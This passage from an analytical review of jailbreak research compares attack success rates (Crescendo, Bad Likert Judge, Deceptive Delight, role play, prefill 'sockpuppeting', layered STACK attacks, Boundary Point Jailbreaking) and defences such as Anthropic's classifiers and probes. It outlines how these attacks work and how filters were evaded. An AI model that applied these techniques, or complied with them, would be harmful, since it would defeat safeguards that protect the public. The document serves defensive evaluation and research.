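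On harmful requests, Bad Likert Judge succeeded 45.9% of the time and Crescendo 43.2%. Two simpler methods did better. Putting the request inside a story in a single message succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the goal, and role play succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time. The old DAN prompts succeeded 7.5% to 9.2% of the time, which is consistent with the decline of well-known prompts after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

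The post concludes that multi-turn attacks are generally more effective than single-turn ones, but its single-turn average includes weak methods such as asking the model to repeat one word thousands of times. The best single message is a more relevant comparison for an attacker, and a plain story beat both multi-turn attacks. The researchers had also picked the two multi-turn methods they had found most effective, which did not include Deceptive Delight, although they had published it only weeks earlier.

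The 45.9% is well below the 75% on unfiltered models, but the products also had their own safeguards, people scored the responses instead of an automated judge, and the prompts may have differed. Changes like these can reorder a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge looked for keywords and 2.7% with a stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the order of two other attacks. Deceptive Delight's 65%, Bad Likert Judge's 75% and Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4 therefore can't be used to rank the three techniques.

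The two techniques' mechanisms are easier to compare than their scores. Like Crescendo, both build on the model's own earlier text and end by asking for more of it. Unlike Crescendo, they state the forbidden subject openly in the first message, where a filter could detect it. Deceptive Delight adds a fixed script of two or three turns to the familiar tactic of disguising a request as a story. Bad Likert Judge has the stronger claim to be new, because it exploits a task that became common only when researchers began using language models as judges.

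### The DeepSeek test

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its open models in January 2025, and by the end of the month Unit 42 had tested Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo on one of them. All three techniques got past the model's refusals. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes seven scenarios. Three used Bad Likert Judge to request malicious software and phishing emails, two used Crescendo to ask about dangerous substances and devices, and two used Deceptive Delight to request attack code.

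The answers varied in usefulness. Bad Likert Judge first produced a general overview of how malware works, then specific guidance and code after further prompts. Unit 42 called the code from one Deceptive Delight scenario "semi-rudimentary". It claimed high bypass rates but gave no rate, number of attempts or judging method. It did not run the same scenarios on another developer's model, so the test can't show that DeepSeek's model was weaker than its rivals. Unit 42's earlier results suggest that many of those rivals would have failed too.

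The tested model was distilled, meaning it was a smaller model trained on a larger model's output. Unit 42 says only that it was among the most popular and largest of its kind. The team saw no reason to think that the versions on DeepSeek's website would respond differently, but they might, because a distilled model may not inherit the larger model's refusals and a hosted service can add filters. Pliny the Prompter had named DeepSeek among the services whose filters gave him the most trouble.

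Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek* presents the result as a finding about the whole platform. The article quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive on the lessons for security chiefs and ends with the company's Secure AI by Design tools.

### What a name adds and an unnamed model hides

Security researchers have long given software flaws memorable names and announced them to the press, and the names help others find and test the techniques. Within about a week of the December post, Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* reported trying the technique on Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek. All three complied, but their answers were general and fairly mild, and Gemini refused to write malicious code. Some of these answers might not have counted as successes on Unit 42's scale.

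Press coverage of the techniques was uncritical and sometimes inaccurate. Dark Reading's *AI Chatbots Ditch Guardrails After 'Deceptive Delight' Cocktail* repeated the attention-span explanation without questioning it and listed general advice on prompt injection, such as limiting a model's access to company systems. Those steps reduce the damage if someone hijacks a model that can act on other software, but they don't stop it from writing forbidden text for its user. The Hacker News (2025) described Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as examples of many-shot jailbreaking, which works quite differently. Data Center Knowledge's *AI Exploit Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs* misreported the 60-point rise in jailbreak success as a 60% higher likelihood of a successful cyber-attack.

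That headline also attributes a result to OpenAI, although Unit 42 deliberately left the models unnamed. The Hacker News lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia as the makers of the six models without giving a source. Even if the list is right, readers can't match the companies to the results, so they can't tell who made Model 5, which had the best result.

Unit 42 says it anonymised the models because it could not test every one and did not want to give false impressions of particular providers. This is a fair concern, because readers would have treated results for six or eight models as a ranking. But anonymity prevents the most useful follow-up, which is to repeat the test later and see whether a developer has fixed the flaw. That requires the model's name, its version and the original success rate. Unit 42 published success rates without names, and Microsoft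 named the models that accepted Skeleton Key but gave no success rates.

Because the report doesn't name the models it tested, a developer has no public finding about its own model to answer. It can decline to say whether its model was tested, and if it retrains the model, outsiders can't connect the change to the report. A low score for a later model wouldn't show that the developer had responded, because the earlier model may have been the one that resisted the attack. Techopedia wrote on 6 January that the companies did not seem to have patched Bad Likert Judge. That was a reasonable inference from three chatbots a week after the disclosure, but it is little evidence of what the companies did later.

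Privately notifying developers could have made up for part of this, as it did with Crescendo. The two Unit 42 posts say that Palo Alto Networks shared its findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who use them to protect their customers. Neither post mentions telling the developers of the tested models.

Palo Alto Networks also sells the kind of defence its posts recommend. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to language models, lists the company's Prisma AIRS among the filtering services its customers can add. This commercial interest gives the company a reason to test models with their filters off, publish the alarming figure first and present filters as the remedy. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the comparison of three platforms reported that filters raised false alarms and missed attacks. Buyers have little independent evidence to check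 such posts against. Woods (2025), who compared 13 security tools for language models, found little formal evaluation of how well these products work.

A company with a commercial interest can still name the models it tests, however. Cisco also sells security products, and its researchers named the open models in their test of multi-turn attacks, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek v3.1, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, also named the developers of the ten filter models he tested, including Meta, Google and Nvidia. Anyone can download an open model and repeat such a test on the same version.

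## Filters that cover whole classes of attack

Most of the developers' responses to the 2024 disclosures dealt with one technique at a time. Anthropic tried putting warning text around many-shot prompts. Microsoft extended its filters to read whole conversations in response to Crescendo, and used Prompt Shields to block Skeleton Key. Attackers could often get through again by rewording the prompt or switching techniques. From late 2024, researchers published filters that cover more attacks. One approach trains a filter on many variants of an attack as soon as someone notices it. Another tries to block forbidden content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, whatever technique the user chooses.

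### One example of an attack, a thousand variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubt that any fixed defence will hold. Attackers had publicly broken even strong methods, such as circuit breakers, within hours of release, and a decade of research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had made little progress. They propose that developers expect some jailbreaks to work, watch for them, and quickly block each one along with similar ones.

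The method needs only one successful jailbreak. Suppose a reader gets the book-club assistant to reveal a novel's ending by asking for a newspaper report of it. The developer shows this prompt to another language model, which summarises the trick and writes a new prompt that uses it for a different forbidden request. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. They repeated it 1,000 times for each kind of attack, then fine-tuned an input filter on the results mixed with ordinary prompts from WildChat, an open collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

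The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Meta's Llama Guard 2 filter. The six attacks included many-shot jailbreaking, Skeleton Key and Crescendo. For each attack, they also prepared a variant that the filter had not seen in training. The many-shot variant used more examples, the Skeleton Key variant also dictated the opening of the reply, and the Crescendo variant encoded the user's messages.

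After the filter had learned from one example of each attack, the average success rate fell by 99.6% on new requests that used the same attacks and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Text-matching rules written by a model also worked well on the known attacks but did much worse on the variants, as expected of rules that match particular wording. When the filter was trained on 1,000 generated prompts per attack, the average success rate across both tests was about 1.3%, compared with 12% when it was trained on repeated copies of the original example.

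The fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more WildChat prompts than before. However, Peng and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 was probably not trained on WildChat, so the increase may be small partly because fine-tuning adjusted the filter to that dataset. Refusals might rise more on other traffic.

The "unseen" variants also closely resembled the training attacks, and nobody was looking for weaknesses in the retrained filter. The researchers say that an attacker who understood the system might design attacks that evade it. A developer has to notice a jailbreak before it can generate variants, so the method doesn't help against one that its users keep secret. The method suits dangers that take many exchanges to develop, because the developer may have time to respond, but the fix would come too late if a single answer could do great harm.

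### Starting from a list of rules

Two months later, Sharma and colleagues, a group at Anthropic that included some of the same people, published Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained to recognise dangerous content. They are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted or forbidden. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data from it.

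A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the text and rewrites some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model uses descriptions of published techniques to write new attacks, including very long prompts and conversations of several turns. Finally, the researchers add harmless text from outside contractors. The permitted categories are essential for limiting over-refusal, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry could easily learn to block a pupil's chemistry homework.

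Anthropic's system has an input filter and an output filter. The input filter also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter could not detect harmful content written in that code. Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter that waited for the end would either delay the reply or act too late. After every token, Anthropic's output filter scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

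Training such a filter is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the filter has to make a judgment at every token. The researchers could compare the label with the current token's score, *s*_t, or with the highest score so far. The highest score matches real use better, since one high score ends the answer for good. But then only the highest-scoring token affects training, which can make it unstable. They combined the two:

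*p*_t = (1 − *ω*)·*s*_t + *ω*·max(*s*_1, …, *s*_t)

The weight *ω* starts at 0, so every token contributes at first. It rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training, and the filter then trains under the same conditions as in use.

### What paid attackers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had two months and a description of the system's design, and could earn $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

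None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a bug let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Many of the best-scoring attempts mainly fooled the grader, either with harmless-sounding questions or with very long answers that happened to mention the expected points.

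The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. A filter that refuses that much ordinary traffic will block many attacks even if it is poor at recognizing them.

Willison (2025) objected to the contest's goal, arguing that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The goal reflects the threat Anthropic chose to defend against, a non-expert who needs help with every step. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their best participant achieved. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But they assume that the steps are independent and equally hard. The model also fits a complete novice better than a trained chemist,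 who might need help with only two or three steps, so Willison's objection applies most strongly to attackers who already know something about the subject.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to compare the parts of the system, and found that the filters prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training did. A version of Claude with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to 16% of these prompts, compared with about 14% for Claude with refusal training but no filters. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

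### A version for ordinary use, and a public test

Anthropic next built smaller, less strict filters aimed at chemical weapons and tested them on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 86% of them without the filters and 4.4% with them. The 86% is much higher than the 14% from the contest because the contest sample included every sort of failed attempt, while the automated test kept only prompts that had already worked on a model without refusal training. Anthropic had also used its jailbreak collection to help choose the filters' thresholds, so the 4.4% may be somewhat lower than the rate on new attacks.

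On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. Running the filters increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one of their methods as universal and judged another borderline. The successful methods included codes, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

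Anthropic argues that the test was easier than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the filters on what it found. These are fair points, but the test still showed that determined people could find a universal jailbreak for this kind of filter within days. The filter's strength would then depend partly on how quickly the company responded, as in Peng and colleagues' proposal.

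### Reading the answer together with the question

Further attacks on the first design led to the successor system. Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the input filter by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter would miss it. For example, a reader could tell the book-club assistant to call every character by the name of a flower, and a filter that saw only the reply, "It was the tulip", would find no spoiler.

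The researchers therefore replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the incoming prompt and then judges the answer together with the prompt as the model writes, so it could identify which character the tulip was. In a new contest with eight questions, they counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Attackers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one.

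The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front to read everything and pass only the suspicious tenth of traffic to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without affecting users. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

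The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes numbers the chat model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. This costs almost nothing. Training it raised the same difficulty with labels as before. Two answers may share a harmless opening and differ only later, when one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight:

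*w*_t = exp(*z*_t/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*/*τ*)

*z*_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, the sum covers all positions in the answer, and *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it need not flag the opening. A high score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer.

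The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score weights the two almost equally. Together they did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The table shows each design's running cost relative to the first, the high-risk jailbreaks attackers found, and the share of real traffic it refused.

| Design | Running cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
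|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and matters for deployment, since a company can afford to run a nearly free filter on all its traffic. The evidence on robustness is thinner because attackers found so few jailbreaks. If the exchange classifier had been only as strong as the old design, attackers would still have found two or fewer jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts about one time in five. If the final version had been no stronger than the one before it, they would have found one or none about half the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between contests.

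The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own rebuild of the first design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement.

None of the paid attackers found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Contestants also found none for the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Contest results are therefore better evidence of what skilled individuals can do in some tens of hours than of what the most capable attackers can do.

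### Removing a feature from the interface

A developer can also block a family of attacks by rejecting the kind of input they require. Many companies' APIs let customers write the first words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Programmers use it to make a model answer in a particular format or skip its introduction. Attackers can use it to write a compliant opening themselves instead of persuading the model to produce one, and the model then tends to continue as if it had already agreed.

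In 2026 Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested 14 versions of this attack, which he calls sockpuppeting. He asked the models for malicious code and for the text of the system message, making 420 attempts per model. He reports testing 11 models but gives results for ten.

| Model | Reached through | Interface accepts invented reply | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
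| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Own server | Yes | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own server | Yes | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Own server | Yes | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

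The three models scored zero because the interface never passed them the requests, so the scores don't measure how well the models resist the attack. Do cites earlier research in which a similar attack succeeded 77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that scored zero here. Programs for running open models locally usually accept prefill unless the administrator blocks it. Whether a closed model is exposed to the attack can also depend on which company provides access. Do lists OpenAI's own API as rejecting prefill, but he was able to use it on GPT-4o through Microsoft Azure.

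Blocking prefill, the feature that lets programmers write the start of a model's answer, is an unusually complete fix. A filter has to estimate whether a message is dangerous, but the interface only has to check whether the last message is labeled as the model's, and rewording an attack doesn't change that label. The check causes no false alarms in the usual sense, though programmers lose a convenient tool. An OpenAI engineer told customers that the company would not offer prefill because it got around some of the safety training. Anthropic once recommended prefill but removed it with Claude 4.6 and suggested other ways to control the format of an answer.

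The rule stops an attacker from starting the model's next reply, but the attacker can still invent earlier replies as long as the last message comes from the user. Many-shot jailbreaking through an API uses invented earlier replies, so the rule would not affect it.

### Where the protection is strong and where it is thin

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has attacked systems from most leading developers and helped them fix the weaknesses it found. *State of Jailbreaks*, by its researcher Xander Davies, compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, but the team had still broken every model it had tried.

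Davies attributes the gain to deliberate work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and special training. The models' growing intelligence explains little of it. In a public contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the differences were far smaller than 40-fold. This matters for forecasts because some people had expected smarter models to recognize tricks on their own.

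The gains are uneven because they come from targeted work. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, which the developer had focused on, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Breaking models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong protection against some kinds of misuse while people post offensive output from the same model on X. Davies saw much less progress on open models, whose users can alter the weights and remove the safeguards.

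He acknowledges that hours of expert time are a rough measure, because they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. If the discoverer of the seven-hour attack published it, the next person might need only ten minutes. He expects attacks to become more sophisticated wherever determined people keep trying.

### An attack designed for several layers

Anthropic and OpenAI both put layers of safeguards around their strongest models, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. If an input filter, the model's refusals and an output filter each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. That estimate doesn't hold against an attacker who works on each layer separately.

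In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a test system with input and output filters around an open model, Qwen3-14B. The best filter was another open model, Gemma 2, given a few labelled examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a specialised filter that Google had trained from the same base model. None of three existing attacks succeeded against it on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent purpose.

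The researchers then designed an attack for layered systems that finds a weakness in each part in turn and combines them in one prompt. It succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, even though the judge counted only the most harmful answers and the filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. Testing with only ready-made attacks would have made the system look perfect.

The attack required the researchers to know which layer had blocked each attempt. At the time, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 revealed this to customers. Returning the same error message for every layer would hide it, but perhaps not for long. When the researchers developed the attack on different filters and then tried it on the target without practice, it still worked on 33% of requests. The experiment used small open models, so neither percentage applies to a commercial system. But the experiment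 does weaken the case for judging a layered defence by a contest of limited length, a criticism McKenzie and colleagues make of Anthropic's first test.

### How much a jailbroken model can still do

Jailbreaks that get past strong filters often make the model worse at its task, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. If a universal jailbreak made the model less capable, it would be less dangerous than its success rate suggests.

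In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this effect is fading. The Anthropic team collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used some kind of code. Most came from its bounty programme and from expert testers at the British and American government institutes. They applied each jailbreak to harmless biology questions from five public tests, on Claude models from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

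When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time lost 7.7%. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did in normal use. Stronger models seem to lose less mainly because they can read codes that weaker ones can't. Jailbreaks that relied on role play or false instructions lowered the scores of every model above Haiku by only a few percent.

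Across the models, jailbreaks still reduced performance by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model carried out by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average, so jailbreaks may still hamper long tasks more than single questions. The study covers one company's models and assumes that harmless biology is a fair stand-in for dangerous biology.

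A jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities doesn't help an attacker if the filter blocks the prompt, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Jailbreaks that used complicated codes sometimes did, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. An expert tester's jailbreak got 84% of requests through on two of the three protected models and reduced ability by 10% to 14%.

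The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that researchers at the UK institute developed. It searches for text that, placed before a question, stops the filter from flagging it. The question itself stays unchanged, so the model can answer almost normally. On 25 harmful biology requests, the method evaded the deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

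The result came four months after Cunningham and colleagues reported that paid attackers had found no universal jailbreak for the final version of the filter. Those attackers worked by hand, whereas a program can make a very large number of attempts. Such a search presumably submits many prompts that the filter blocks, which account monitoring could notice, but this test measured only the classifier. A developer could also train the filter on the strings the search finds, the situation Rapid Response was designed for, although the attacker could then run the search again.

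## The 2024 techniques tested on later models

A later model may refuse an exact copy of a 2024 jailbreak prompt but comply when the same technique is reworded. Some tests on models from 2025 and 2026 replay old prompts, some apply a known technique with new messages, and others use newer attacks built from the same parts. Old prompts almost never worked on two of the strongest models, but new conversations worked far more often.

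### Replaying old prompts

Failure First, a self-published research programme on attacks against AI systems, built a benchmark called Jailbreak Archaeology to test prompts of different ages on current models. It has 64 scenarios: 17 persona prompts like DAN, 12 encoded requests, ten versions of Crescendo, eight many-shot prompts, seven versions of Skeleton Key, and ten attacks from 2025 that exploit a model's written reasoning. At least one scenario uses the original DAN prompt. Failure First doesn't say in its post how closely the others follow published text.

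The pilot tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 with 3.2 billion parameters and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion. Each received five scenarios from every group except Crescendo. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each model complied.

| Type of attack | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (2022–23) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Encoded requests (2023) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
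| Many-shot (2024) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Skeleton Key (2024) | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reasoning exploits (2025) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 4 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Failure First suggests that safety training makes old attacks less effective while new abilities create new vulnerabilities. The Llama results loosely fit this pattern, but on DeepSeek-R1 the oldest attack worked as well as the newest. Failure First calls its findings preliminary, and with five scenarios per cell, a single answer changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

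In seven of the ten cases, the encoded requests failed because the small models couldn't decode them and invented harmless messages instead. A model that could read the code would lack this protection unless it had also been trained to refuse such requests.

Failure First then ran all 64 scenarios on two much stronger models, GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.2 never complied, even partially. It decoded every encoded request, stated what the request was and refused. Wei and colleagues got past GPT-4 with Base64 in 2023, so this weakness appears to have narrowed. Claude's compliance rate was also close to zero, but Anthropic's input filter stopped 18 of the 64 scenarios before they reached the model, including ten of the 12 encoded ones.

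The zero success rates are stronger evidence about old prompts in general than about any one technique. An attack that worked 30% of the time would fail in all eight many-shot scenarios about 6% of the time, so this test can't rule out a substantial weakness. Failure First also sent the Crescendo scenarios to the two stronger models as single messages, which removes the gradual escalation that defines the attack. It was still running the multi-turn Skeleton Key tests when it published the post. GPT-5.2 may well resist Crescendo and Skeleton Key, but the published results don't cover either attack in its multi-turn form.

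Old jailbreak prompts sometimes work on new models. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2026, found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbreak is more recent than the 2024 disclosures, but the case shows that a new model can have the same publicly known vulnerability as its predecessor.

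### Developers' own scores

Developers also test new models on known jailbreaks before release, but the test sets have changed. OpenAI tested its o1 model on four sets: jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks applied to its standard forbidden requests, jailbreaks written by human testers, and StrongReject, an academic benchmark. The second set is the closest to a fixed retest of the prompts people had shared online. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* says that the GPT-5 safety document, published a year later, still included StrongReject results, and that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on the benchmark.

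OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of fixed set, with prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The requests concern biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI calls these prompts "known jailbreaks", though few people outside the company know them. The attacker models may have rediscovered role play or false authority on their own, but the set doesn't test the published 2024 attacks by name, so there is no score for Skeleton Key, for example.

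OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement because, as OpenAI acknowledges, prompts chosen for beating older models make those models look weak. To check that Astra had not merely memorised the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI used a separate attacker model, which contributed nothing to the training data, to write half the prompts in each fixed set.

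A second test addresses the weakness of fixed sets. Attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the defender's version of the per-request success rate, so the score cannot rise as *n* grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models here too, although the test's attackers were quite different from those used in training.

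The system card also reports that Astra followed instructions from the operator or OpenAI 99.99% of the time in tests where a user tried to override them. Skeleton Key is a similar attack, but it often targets the model's training instead of a written instruction, so the score doesn't show how Astra would respond to it.

### The same technique in new words

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with its new safe-completion training. Within a day, the security company Tenable (2025) had used a version of Crescendo to get the model to give instructions for an incendiary weapon in four questions. The tester posed as a history student, expressed interest in the weapon's history, asked about materials and finally asked for expert detail.

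The technique came from 2024, but the messages were new. The conversation also borrowed from past-tense rewriting, since each question was ostensibly about history. Later flagship models are still more willing to answer questions about the past, as Said and Sani found with GPT-5.1, so the historical setting may have contributed as much as the escalation.

Tenable published screenshots of one successful conversation but did not say how many it tried, so the result shows that the attack could work but not how often. The post ends by recommending Tenable AI Exposure, a product for controlling the AI tools a company's staff use. SC Media quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was continually improving its safeguards and that testing before release took about 5,000 hours. That testing did not prevent a jailbreak with a well-known method, although the testers may have concentrated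 on more dangerous subjects.

Cisco, whose researchers had earlier run multi-turn attacks on open models, ran a much larger test. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks and, on average, about 466 attacks within multi-turn conversations. The table shows the ASR per attack for eight of the models. The single-message figures for the Amazon models are calculated from the difference Cisco reports between the two tests.

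| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Jailbreak Archaeology also tested two of these models. The old prompts never worked on GPT-5.2, while 23.5% of the attacks using Cisco's conversations succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were nearly zero and 13.0%. The tests used different requests and judges, and Failure First reached the models through coding tools, so the gap does not reflect adaptation alone. But it is large, and its direction is what one would expect if developers had trained against prompts they had already seen.

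Conley and Chang also found that, of the five strategies they analysed, Crescendo had the lowest average success rate, at 20.0%, and role play had the highest, at 29.9%. The oldest technique was therefore the most successful when attackers could use several turns, even though the fixed DAN personas of 2023 now almost never work. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, since the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart within every strategy.

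Cisco's 20.0% figure for Crescendo is well below the 56.2% that Russinovich and colleagues measured on GPT-4, but the difference doesn't show that models have become more resistant. Russinovich and colleagues used a program that could delete refused questions and try again, Cisco used different requests, and its figure is an average across models as different as Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok.

Cisco's success rate is per attack, and its 6,986 multi-turn attacks come from only 1,456 conversations, or nearly five attacks in each. The share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher than the per-attack rate. Attacks in the same conversation are also likely to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent attacks, and there were only about 97 conversations per model. Six of the models scored between 11% and 14%, too close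 together to rank.

The single-message and multi-turn attacks also seem to cover different subjects, so the Nova models may have done better in conversation because the requests were easier to refuse, not because the models resist persuasion. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and uses its report to argue for the multi-turn testing it performs. But it names every model and publishes both scores, so other researchers can check the ranking.

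### Descendants of the 2024 techniques

On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's release, the security company NeuralTrust described another jailbreak of the model (Jordà, 2025, *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*). Using Echo Chamber, the company's own method, the attacker plants a few words in harmless text and then asks the model to build on its own replies. If the conversation stalls, the attacker raises the stakes of the story or changes its point of view.

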